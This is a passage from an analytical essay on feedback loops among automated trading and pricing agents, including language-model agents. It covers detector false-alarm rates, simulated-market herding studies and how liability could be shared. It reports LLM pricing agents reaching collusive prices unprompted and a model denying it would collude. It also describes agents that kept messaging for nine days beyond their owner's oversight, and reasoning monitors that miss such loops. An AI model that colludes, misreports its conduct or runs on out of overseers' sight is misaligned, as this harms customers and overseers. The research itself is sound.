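Runaway loops are rare, so even a very accurate detector's alarms will usually be false. An exchange that monitored 5,000 stocks in one-minute windows would check 1.95 million windows in a 390-minute US trading day. If its detector gave one false alarm per 10,000 windows, it would give 195 false alarms a day, or 975 in a five-day week. If one real runaway loop occurred that week and the detector caught it, only one of the week's 976 alarms would be real.

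For half the alarms to be real, the exchange could have only one false alarm a week, or one in 9.75 million windows. Stricter thresholds delay detection. If Sornette's formula holds for them, cutting the risk of a false alarm from 5% to one in 10,000 requires about five times as many events. A loop with a branching ratio of 1.2 that starts from ten events would then run for 16 rounds instead of 8 before there was an even chance of detecting it, and its activity would have grown more than 18-fold instead of about fourfold.

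A second, independent check that wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 100 would cut the false alarms to about ten a week, alongside the real one. But independent checks are hard to find. News raises trading volume, volatility and VPIN together, so three detectors based on them may all be wrong at once.

A detector that raises many false alarms is quite useful for triggering brief automatic pauses but close to useless for summoning people. If each of 195 false alarms a day paused a single share for five seconds, the average share would lose a fifth of a second of trading, which hardly anyone would notice. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the exchange would need five people working through the whole trading day. It could afford them, but they would find one real case among nearly a thousand alarms and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. They would also be too late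 for anything resembling the flash crash.

### Groups of language-model agents

Detectors for language-model agents have a much shorter track record. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, proposed several indicators for systems in which models read one another's output. They include "contagion velocity", the time an error takes to reach half of the agents, and the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour. These indicators would suit a loop made of messages, where volume and price reveal little. However, the paper is conceptual and leaves the experiments for later. Someone would also have to recognise the error before timing its spread.

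Narayanan and Nagaraj did report results, from a simulated bank with 17 agents. Their monitor compares each agent's written reasoning with an approved baseline. After recalibration, it flagged every agent whose reasoning had drifted and none of the others. But the test was very small and artificial, and it looked for a different fault. Agents in a runaway loop may reason exactly as they always have. The two booksellers' rules never changed, so a monitor of this type would not have flagged either of them, even when the price reached $23 million.

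Research on diagnosing failures gives some idea of how hard it is to recognise a runaway loop. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues gave language models the logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method named the agent responsible 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the agents in this study worked on a shared task, the logs were in one place, and the failure was already known. A monitor looking for a loop between firms would usually have none of these advantages.

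### What a fair test would involve

Nearly all the favourable evidence comes from people who knew when the crash had happened before they chose their measure. Calculating VPIN alone means choosing a bucket size, a number of buckets and a method of classifying trades, and Abad and colleagues calculated 840 versions of it for each share. With that many versions, one will almost always seem to have predicted any given event.

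A convincing test would fix the formula, the settings and the alarm threshold in advance, then run the detector on live data and publish every alarm. The score would include misses and false alarms as well as successes, and how many rounds remained before the damage was done, since an alarm at the peak is of little use. The detector should also have to beat simple measures such as current volume and volatility, as Andersen and Bondarenko insisted. Following Sornette, researchers should test an outside surge as an explanation for each burst as thoroughly as they test feedback.

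Such a trial would measure false alarms quickly. If the windows were independent, about 30,000 quiet ones without a false alarm would be good evidence that the rate was below one in 10,000. The exchange in the example checks that many windows in about six minutes. Measuring how many real loops the detector catches would take far longer. If it caught nine of the first ten, its true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. At one runaway a week, collecting 100 cases would take about two years, and crashes on the scale of May 2010 are too rare to measure how often the detector would catch them.

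Researchers could get more cases by using smaller events, such as brief crashes in single shares, or by creating loops among agents in a sandbox. In a sandbox, they would know exactly when each loop began and what its gain was. But a detector tuned to artificial loops may miss real ones, so they would need to test it on both.

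## Do language-model agents amplify one another?

The need for a better detector depends partly on how language-model agents behave in groups. If they steady a market by buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high, present monitoring may be enough. But if they tend to buy and sell together, an examiner who tests each agent separately could approve them all and still miss the danger. The evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from simulated markets.

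### When forecasts set the price

The most direct test of feedback is by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* They repeated an experiment that economists had earlier run with people. Six agents forecast the price of a good in each of 50 rounds, and earned more the closer they came. Their average forecast then largely determined the price, which all six saw before forecasting again. In one kind of market the feedback was positive:

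pₜ = (20/21)(fₜ + 3) + εₜ.

In the other it was negative:

pₜ = (20/21)(123 − fₜ) + εₜ.

Here pₜ is the price, fₜ is the average forecast for that round and εₜ is a small random term. The first market resembles share trading, because people buy when they expect a higher price, and their buying raises it. The second resembles farming, because farmers grow more when they expect a higher price, and the larger harvest lowers it. Both markets are in equilibrium when everyone forecasts 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5 in the first market and 50.5 in the second.

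With agents based on GPT-4, the price settled in both markets. Under negative feedback it reached 60 in 10 to 15 rounds, compared with about ten for people, and under positive feedback it quickly settled slightly above 60. GPT-3.5 agents needed about 25 rounds under negative feedback, and under positive feedback the price swung widely without settling at 60. Every agent saw the full price history, but the researchers varied how many rounds of its own earlier reasoning it could reread. The price settled when GPT-4 agents could reread three or five rounds, but it didn't settle in either market when they could reread only one.

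In the positive market, both people and models followed trends. If each forecast is modelled as the last price plus β times the last change, the average β was 0.67 for people, similar for GPT-4 and higher for GPT-3.5. If every agent has a β of 0.67, the feedback nearly doubles a disturbance before damping it: a price that starts 1 above its resting level rises to 1.59 above it in the next round, then 1.89, then 1.99, before falling back.

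By the same arithmetic, swings in the positive market grow without end only if β is above 1.05. In the negative market the limit is 0.025, because the price alternates between too high and too low, and an agent that extrapolates from the last change overshoots every time. The agents in the negative market mostly ignored trends, and the researchers had told them which kind of market they were in. Trend-following that is fairly safe in the positive market can therefore make swings grow without end in the negative one, so an operator who has tested an agent in the first has learned little about how it will do in the second.

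The agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to what would happen next. At the turning point of one GPT-3.5 bubble, a monitor reading it would have found only optimism. Near the top, one agent cut its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price "to rise further in the next period", a cut that Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model's output. The price stopped rising, and eventually all six agents lowered their forecasts as it fell.

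### Trusting one's own information

Copying others can be sensible. Suppose the price is fixed, each investor gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and the first two investors buy. If a third investor's tip is to sell, the two earlier purchases outweigh it, and the investor does best to buy as well. Everyone after that also does best to buy, whatever their own tips. Economists call this an information cascade.

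In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve System put language models through a cascade experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals. They averaged the results from four models (two versions of Claude, one Llama and one Amazon Nova). Depending on the set-up, the models acted on their private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their private information, they usually traded against the crowd.

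Two variations make this less reassuring. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, as a bank deploying such agents probably would, the models began to join profitable cascades, though still reluctantly. Hansen and Lee also labelled the private signals with colours. The models behaved as before when green stood for good news, but very few of their decisions were rational when red did. A thousand copies of a model with that colour association would make the same mistake at once without copying one another.

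A run on an investment fund is closer to a runaway loop. Investors who withdraw early may force the fund to sell assets cheaply, and those who stay bear the loss, so each withdrawal gives the others more reason to leave. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated such a fund with two kinds of AI investor. One kind used language models, and the other used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it after every try.

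The Q-learners acted together, and when the fund's investment could default, they withdrew too often even if the investment was sound. A few bad experiences had taught them to avoid staying invested, which left them little chance to learn otherwise. The language models reasoned about average returns, so the risk of default hardly affected their decisions. They all withdrew from weak funds and stayed in strong ones. For funds of middling strength, where the best choice depends on what others will do, copies with identical instructions reached different conclusions, and only some withdrew.

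Anand and colleagues consider that disagreement a weakness because it makes the outcome hard to predict. But it may help prevent a runaway loop, for the same reason it helps when agents sell at different prices. The disagreement was also easy to reduce. When the researchers gave each language model a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health instead of the exact figure, the models formed similar beliefs about one another and made much more consistent decisions.

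### Markets with a known fair value

People often create bubbles in laboratory markets, even when they have all the information needed to work out what the asset is worth. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in one of these markets. The asset paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, so 0.7 on average, and cash earned 5% interest. The fair value was therefore 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout the 30 rounds. The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and 19 markets with people.

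The table gives the typical distance between the price and the fair value (the square root of the mean squared error).

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People | 20.7 |

Even the worst model stayed much closer to fair value than people did. But the averages don't show how differently the models behaved. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash. With GPT-3.5 the price kept rising, and with Gemini it was well below 14 but later recovered.

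Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed the six models, with four copies of each. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble smaller than is usual in markets with human traders. With one bubble in three runs, the true bubble rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the experiment can't establish whether mixing models is safer.

More recent work found more bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), language-model traders in a simulated auction extrapolated from recent prices and reproduced several patterns known from human experiments. Changing the traders' instructions could make the bubbles considerably larger or smaller.

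### Capable models that err together

The best argument for worrying about correlation comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They divide each agent's trade into a part that moves the price towards its true value and a remainder. If the remainders are unrelated, they cancel in a large market. If their average correlation is ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of the average remainder among N agents is

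(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same however many there are.

To measure ρ, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model and had a floor of 0.010 for a large group, which implies a correlation just under one half. Ten agents would already be close to that floor, at about 0.011. Ten independent agents would have a variance of 0.002, and a thousand would have almost none.

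Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Encouraging more model companies might therefore not give a supervisor the variety they hoped for. The evidence is weaker than a sample of 21 pairs suggests, because the pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect six of the 21 data points.

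Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which the true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. Each simulation mixed copies of one language model with traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. When all the traders were language models, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

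Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively, buying about 1.51 shares for every dollar the price was too low, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet. In this simulation, the price moves by δ times the agents' average order, where δ is larger in markets with fewer waiting orders. If the agents buy an average of λ shares per dollar of pricing error, and have enough cash and shares, each round multiplies the error by 1 − δλ.

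That formula implies a danger in the aggressive strategy. If δ is 0.5, Gemini's agents cut a $20 error to about $5 in one round. If δ is 1.5, they overshoot, and the $20 error becomes one of about $25 in the other direction, then $32, and keeps growing. Sonnet's more cautious agents also overshoot in that market, but their errors shrink. Gemini would therefore steady a busy market best but be the first to destabilise a thin one. Ross and colleagues mention that the agents increased peak instability while reducing the average error.

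The researchers next gave every agent eight comments a round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average error rose to five to seven times what it was with random traders alone. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. When the comments were mixed and vague, every trade was in the right direction.

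This is strong evidence that agents can make the same mistake together, but weaker evidence that they amplify one another. The comments told them to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they follow instructions. Agents who fully believed that a value of 100 was 25–30% too high would sell until the price was about 77 to 80, then stop. This herding on a false signal would happen even if no agent could see the effect of another's trades.

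### Speculators who exploit trend-followers

Amplification can also be profitable. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes simulations Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The simulated speculators use Q-learning and are not language models. The simplest ones learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which kept their joint profits high. The researchers then enabled the speculators to anticipate how today's trades would change tomorrow's market.

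In the study *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the planners learned to manipulate the price without communicating. When the asset's value rose, they bought together and pushed the price above that value. Other traders, who buy whatever has been rising, pushed it higher, and the planners sold to them on the way down. According to the study's summary, the traders who would normally correct such a price have limited means to do so.

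Language models could act as both the trend-follower and the planner in this loop. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' positive market, trend-followers would turn a push of 1 into a rise of almost 2, a reaction that a planner can exploit. A trend-following agent might look harmless in all its operator's tests and become part of a bubble only when it interacts with another operator's planner. None of these studies put the two kinds of agent in the same market.

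### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the agents knew. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a private signal, so agents that trusted their information acted differently. In Ross and colleagues' study, every agent saw the same comments, and trusting them led the agents to act alike. Trusting one's information is therefore safe when it is private but dangerous when it is shared, as it often will be in real markets, where agents read the same news.

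It also matters whether the agents can compare the price with a fair value. Henning and colleagues' traders could calculate one by dividing two numbers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' forecasters could not, and in the positive market forecasting a rise helps cause one, so trend-followers are usually rewarded. Most share prices fall between these two cases.

The age of the models explains some of the rest. GPT-3.5 was among the least stable in both experiments that used it, and its successors did better. But Ross and colleagues' results suggest that models that perform better individually are also more likely to give the same answer when they are wrong.

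The largest gap in the evidence is how agents behave under stress. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has tested whether agents become more correlated in a crisis, when it would matter most. A supervisor could learn something about this before a crisis by giving many firms' agents the same invented emergencies and comparing their answers. Ross and colleagues recommend audits of correlation across whole populations of models. Such audits would find agents that err together, but would detect a feedback loop only if they also fed each agent's answers to the others.

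### Language models that set prices

The best-measured feedback loop between language-model agents is in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete to sell similar products over 300 rounds. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, and saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

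Prices were well above the competitive level in all the main settings, but how far above depended on a few words in the agents' instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each, the first version led to substantially higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. The agents' notes help explain why. When the researchers replaced the plans in an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent raised its price by about 5% of a monopolist's profit margin.

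Fish and colleagues also estimated how each price depended on the previous round. With the first instructions, an agent kept 48.4 cents of a $1 rise in its own price and added 10.3 cents for a $1 rise in its rival's. If both prices rise by $1, both are about 59 cents higher in the next round and less than a cent higher after nine. With the second instructions, both are 30 cents higher in the next round. The gain is well below one in both cases, so these agents keep prices high without pushing them up indefinitely. But the estimates are averages over ordinary rounds, and the agents might respond differently to a price far outside their experience.

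The result also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two sellers used different kinds of pricing agent. The agents reached high prices far sooner than the software at German petrol stations, which took about a year. An operator can't rule the problem out by asking the model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

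### Agents that shop and bargain

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses such as restaurants. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. With ideal search results, the top models found customers nearly the best possible deals, but they did much worse as the market grew.

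Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. This could easily start a loop between operators. A restaurant whose agent answers first wins the order, so its rivals speed up their agents, and the first restaurant must then speed up its own again. The race would resemble the one among high-frequency traders, and customers would gain nothing from it. Bansal and colleagues measured the bias but did not let the businesses adapt to it.

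Insurance agents may also amplify one another. Ross and colleagues describe hospitals whose agents word claims to earn as much as possible, and insurers whose agents look for reasons to refuse them. Each side's success gives the other a reason to become more aggressive. The paper offers no data on this, but it is a good example of a loop that would not appear in any price feed.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) used real goods. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked briefly with Claude about their tastes, and had an agent trade on their behalf. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's bargaining results more than its instructions did, whereas in Fish and colleagues' experiment a few words in the instructions changed prices a great deal. The tasks are too different for these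 results to show which matters more. Supervision would be easier if the model mattered more, since there are far fewer models than sets of instructions.

### A conversation that lasted nine days

Outside simulations, the clearest documented loop between language-model agents is a conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that had email, file storage and accounts on Discord, a chat service. Early on, the owner of two agents, Ash and Flux, saw them replying to each other repeatedly, panicked and shut Flux down. It was a false alarm, because a person had been joining in every few messages and prompting them to continue.

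The researchers then tried to create a real loop. Someone who did not own the agents told each to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a further question. The agents kept exchanging messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. In that time they designed a system for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a program to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. The owner stepped in only after more than a week.

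The person who started the exchange knew about it all along, but the owner, who paid for it, had little to notice. The exchange used sixty thousand tokens, or roughly 45,000 words at 5,000 a day, which costs very little. It also wasn't growing, because each message led to exactly one reply (a branching ratio of one). If a third agent had joined and all three had answered every message from the others, each message would have led to two replies, and the tenth round of replies alone would have contained 1,024 messages.

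An agent may also recognise a loop and do nothing about it. In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and began replying to them. Ash described the error correctly but did not intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to correct it. A limit on consecutive automatic replies, similar to the throttle that European rules require for trading algorithms, would have been more dependable.

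Ash and Flux had the same owner, who could read both sides of the conversation and stop either agent. Even this case, the easiest for an operator, produced one false alarm and one long delay. If the agents had had different owners, each owner would have seen an agent doing as it was asked, at trivial cost.

### What would settle the question

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will place language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. Its planners want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated. A project poster also lists amplification under stress as a subject, and studying it would begin to fill the largest gap in the research. BIS announced the project in June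 2026, lists it as ongoing and has not posted results.

These simulations apply only partly to real markets. They can show what is possible, such as high prices without any instruction to collude, and Fish and colleagues' result deserves particular weight because it held when the model was changed. They are weak evidence of how often such outcomes will occur, because most used a handful of models, a few runs and a single asset, and often filled the market with copies of one model. Memory settings, colours and single phrases all changed the outcome. Real firms will also adjust their agents after losing money, which could damp a feedback loop or, if they all adopt the same fix, strengthen it.

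Goldstein is more optimistic about simulations because AI agents, unlike people, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. Even if that is true of Q-learners, it removes only one difficulty. An agent that behaves identically in the laboratory and the real market will still produce different results if the real market has other traders, more borrowing or fewer waiting orders. In Ross and colleagues' model, changing δ alone can turn a stabilising agent into a destabilising one.

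The quantity to measure is the gain, which depends on how much the agents trade after a price change and how far those trades move the price. Suppose a 1% fall leads them to sell $50 million of shares, and it takes $100 million of selling to lower the price by 1%. The gain is 0.5. In a crisis, they might sell $80 million after the same fall, and $50 million of selling might be enough to lower the price by 1%, so the gain would be 1.6. Accurate data from calm days could therefore make the risk of amplification in a crisis look smaller than it is.

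Measuring whether language-model agents amplify one another requires order records that identify which trades came from language models, and which model and version each agent used. Goldstein notes that researchers can't currently tell which traders rely on which algorithms. There may also be few such trades to study. Traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026) for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while.

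Once such agents are common, outages will be an especially good test of whether they amplify price swings, because an outage removes one group of agents for reasons unrelated to the market. If the swings fade faster during an outage, the missing agents had probably been amplifying them. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 offered such a test, but only to someone who knew which agents depended on those models.

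Evidence may come from shopping sooner than from finance. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. A marketplace could offer such a tool to sellers in randomly chosen product categories and compare how long price changes last in those categories and in the others. Randomizing by category rather than by seller would avoid the problem that makes ordinary A/B tests miss feedback loops.

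## Who is responsible when no operator sees the loop?

Even with proof that two firms' agents amplified each other, responsibility for the damage still depends on who caused it, who should have noticed it in time, and who should pay for it. These may be different people. A driver who has a heart attack at the wheel can cause a crash without doing anything wrong, and an insurer may pay for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that society may hold someone accountable for harm from software because they have money, can explain what happened or hold a senior position, even if they did not directly cause it.

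### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The first difficulty is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He thought each person should be judged by whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted knowingly and could have done otherwise. He thought it a mistake to blame only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole.

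Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996, listing the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and software companies' practice of owning programs while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning raises all four barriers.

Responsibility is harder to assign for a loop between firms than within a government department, where officials share an employer that can read their files. Reid and colleagues point out that even a complete record may contain no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They call this "diffuse causation" and think investigators can attribute such harm only to all the participating agents together.

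Someone in a large group can also say that the harm would have happened without them. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this excuse because if it clears one person, it clears everyone in turn. He would count an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient action been present. In the earlier market of 100 sellers with a reaction strength of 1.2, the loop survives any one seller's withdrawal, since 84 sellers are enough to keep the gain above one. But 83 are not enough, so every seller is indispensable to some group of 84 and counts as a cause. This settles little, because the test counts all 100 sellers as causes without ranking them.

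Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), described a different problem, which can arise with only one operator. His premise was that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. A machine that keeps learning after its sale may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so neither has enough control. Society is unlikely to give up such machines, so nobody will justly be to blame for some harms. In one of his examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money.

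The booksellers' case suggests that learning isn't essential to the problem. Each bookseller could predict its own program exactly, but neither knew how the other's would respond. The argument is weaker where it infers a lack of control from a failure to predict a particular act. Someone who releases an unpredictable machine can still restrict what it does, and Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. Thompson similarly thinks an executive can be responsible for a specific mistake without having foreseen it, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

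Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap. Kiener (2025) argues that when AI causes harm, many people are usually responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that other writers have been too quick to conclude, mainly because of their method, that joint action unavoidably leaves a shortfall of individual responsibility. Both objections seem right about the booksellers, since either could have set a price ceiling and neither did.

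But we can identify many responsible people without knowing how much each of them owes. Thompson observes that the total blame due to individuals may still be far smaller than the harm. If two people each left a settings box blank and a market crash followed, what they did would still be less serious than the crash. But compensation doesn't have to match blame, so this gap is a poor reason to leave victims uncompensated.

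### What each bookseller would owe

There is no record of anyone losing money over *The Making of a Fly*. But suppose the price spiral forced a library to replace a lost copy another way, at an extra cost of $1,000.

Each seller was a necessary cause, because the loop would have died out if either had cut its multiplier by about 21%. Only the product of the two multipliers matters, and it would have fallen below 1 if bordeebook had lowered its multiplier from 1.2706 to below 1.0017 (1/0.9983), or if profnath had lowered its own from 0.9983 to below 0.787 (1/1.2706).

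Bordeebook's cut would have shrunk its markup from 27% to less than 0.2%, ending the trade it was probably in, selling books it did not own. Profnath's cut would have left it with the cheapest copy, but it would have earned about $21 less on that copy whenever bordeebook charged $100. A price ceiling of $1,000 would have been a much smaller change, since it would have lost either of them hardly any sales.

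The table shows how different principles would divide the library's loss.

| Principle | Bordeebook pays | Profnath pays | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | $0 to $1,000 | $0 to $1,000 | Whether it was careless to run the rule without a ceiling |
| Equal shares | $500 | $500 | Nothing further, as both were necessary |
| Contribution to gain, compared with copying the rival's price | $1,000 | $0 | Only bordeebook's multiplier is above one |
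| Contribution to gain, compared with ignoring the rival | $500 | $500 | If either seller stops reacting, the gain is zero |
| Cheapest avoider | Perhaps nothing | Perhaps nothing | Who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost |

Each seller's share by contribution depends on the baseline, and choosing one means judging how a normal seller behaves. The sellers' price multipliers compound, so their logarithms add. These are 0.2395 for bordeebook and −0.0017 for profnath. On this measure, bordeebook supplied 100.7% of the growth and profnath slowed it slightly. If a $1,000 charge were split this way, bordeebook would owe $1,007 and profnath would collect $7. That calculation compares each seller with one that copies its rival's price exactly. If we instead compare each with a seller that ignores its rival, removing either seller's reaction stops the loop, and there is no reason to charge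 one more than the other.

Judging fault raises the same question. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a percent is ordinary competition, while charging 27% more than a rival, with no limit, is unusual. But both sellers left their listings unchecked for weeks.

The last row comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party will then take any precaution that is worth its cost. Here that party might be Amazon or, if another company supplied the pricing software, that company, rather than either bookseller. The software company could have protected all its customers with one default price ceiling, and Amazon could have done the same for its whole marketplace. The rule may therefore place the loss on someone who took no part in the loop, and a court that misjudges the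 costs of prevention will place it on the wrong party.

### Ways of sharing the burden

Liability is more predictable when each operator pays only for its own fault. Operators control only their own agents, and they can insure against their own mistakes more easily than against a stranger's. Trading firms already have detailed duties of this kind. But a victim gets nothing if every operator was reasonably careful, which may well happen in a loop.

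Supporters can reply that the law should expect more care. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require an agent to check its constraints, be open about what it doesn't know, test its beliefs against current conditions and keep logs that investigators can use. Such a standard could easily include a ceiling, which would be enough for two booksellers, but a hundred sellers could all meet the standard and still have a joint gain above one. Yao also wants courts to use the logs to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised, but there is no such departure to find in a loop where every agent does only what its user authorised.

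Joint and several liability would help the victim more, because the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible operators, who must then pursue the others for their shares. It is fair to leave the work of dividing the loss to the operators, because they hold the records and the victim does not. But an operator that caused 1% of the loss may have to pay for all of it if the others are bankrupt, abroad or anonymous. Several US states soften this rule by exempting defendants from it if their share of the fault is below a set level. In a market of a hundred similar sellers, though, each seller's share would be so small that the exemption would cover them all.

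Courts have another way to divide liability among a large group. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman harmed by a drug her mother took to sue several of its makers, although she could not tell which had made the pills. Each maker's liability depended on its share of the market. A court could similarly hold sellers liable in proportion to their share of trade, which is much easier to measure than their share of the gain. The analogy is imperfect because the drug was harmful whoever made it, while a pricing agent may be dangerous only in combination with others.

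The case for making the platform pay for harm is strongest when many agents are involved. The platform is easy to find, earns money from the agents' activity, and can spread the cost through its fees. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) considers an agent that does harm after absorbing strategies from thousands of others on a platform for agents. It may be impossible to trace that harm to one person's choices. But the platform chose to let agents interact without moderation, and the paper would judge that choice by the same duty of care as a developer's decision to leave out content filters. It adds that platforms are usually shielded from liability to protect people's speech, and that this reason is weaker when the speakers are software.

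Under broad liability, a venue could become the insurer of everyone who trades on it. It might then ban unusual agents, or charge so much that operators moved to open networks with no venue. A narrower duty would reduce this risk by making the venue liable only if it failed to run specified safeguards, such as a halt when prices pass a published limit.

A compensation fund would spare victims of a loop from having to prove who reacted to whom, a question experts still dispute for the 2010 flash crash. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Governments have also set up international funds for oil spills from tankers. These funds collect money from companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea, and they pay when the shipowner's liability doesn't cover the damage.

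A shared fund can make its members careless. Suppose 100 operators contribute equally, and one saves $10,000 by leaving out a safeguard that would have prevented $100,000 of expected losses. Its contribution rises by only $1,000, so it still saves $9,000. The fund could charge less to operators with approved safeguards and reclaim money from careless ones. It would then need inspectors, but checking that an agent has a price ceiling is much easier than reconstructing a loop.

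Tomašev and colleagues see corporate law as a model because it makes a firm liable as a single entity, so victims don't have to work out each employee's share of the responsibility. This could work if agents had to join a controlled market with common funds. The two booksellers had not formed a group that a court could treat as one entity, and they had no joint account from which to pay.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young was less interested in dividing past losses than in changing the processes that cause harm. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she discussed harms such as sweatshop labour, to which shoppers, retailers and factories contribute while mostly following accepted rules. She argued that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting together, and that those with more power or who benefit more should do more.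 Her approach suits loops well because repairing one output leaves the cause in place, as the fly book's reset showed.

Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that people who ignore such a duty for long enough deserve blame, and that Young was too reluctant to assign blame for the past. Thompson in effect answers this objection by proposing that, after a failure, specific people or bodies be appointed to oversee the structure that produced it. If they neglect the job, they can be blamed for the next failure, however many others contributed to it. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend assigning accountability to particular roles in advance.

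Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, and acknowledges that these qualities conflict. An exchange knows its own market well but depends on trading fees. A regulator is more independent but usually gets the data later and understands it less well. Neither Young's duty nor Thompson's overseers would compensate the library, so they can only supplement a rule about payment.

### Negligence when every agent works as intended

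The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. A loop between two firms' agents involves at least two such groups. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses an agent's relationship with the people it acts for and calls for better auditing and tracing. Those measures would help establish whose agent did what, but they would not settle who is liable when each agent did what its operator wanted.

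Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on accidental harm, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce, an industry-led group, published the final version in July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have often cited the group's earlier ones. The taskforce expects existing contract and tort law to be flexible enough for AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

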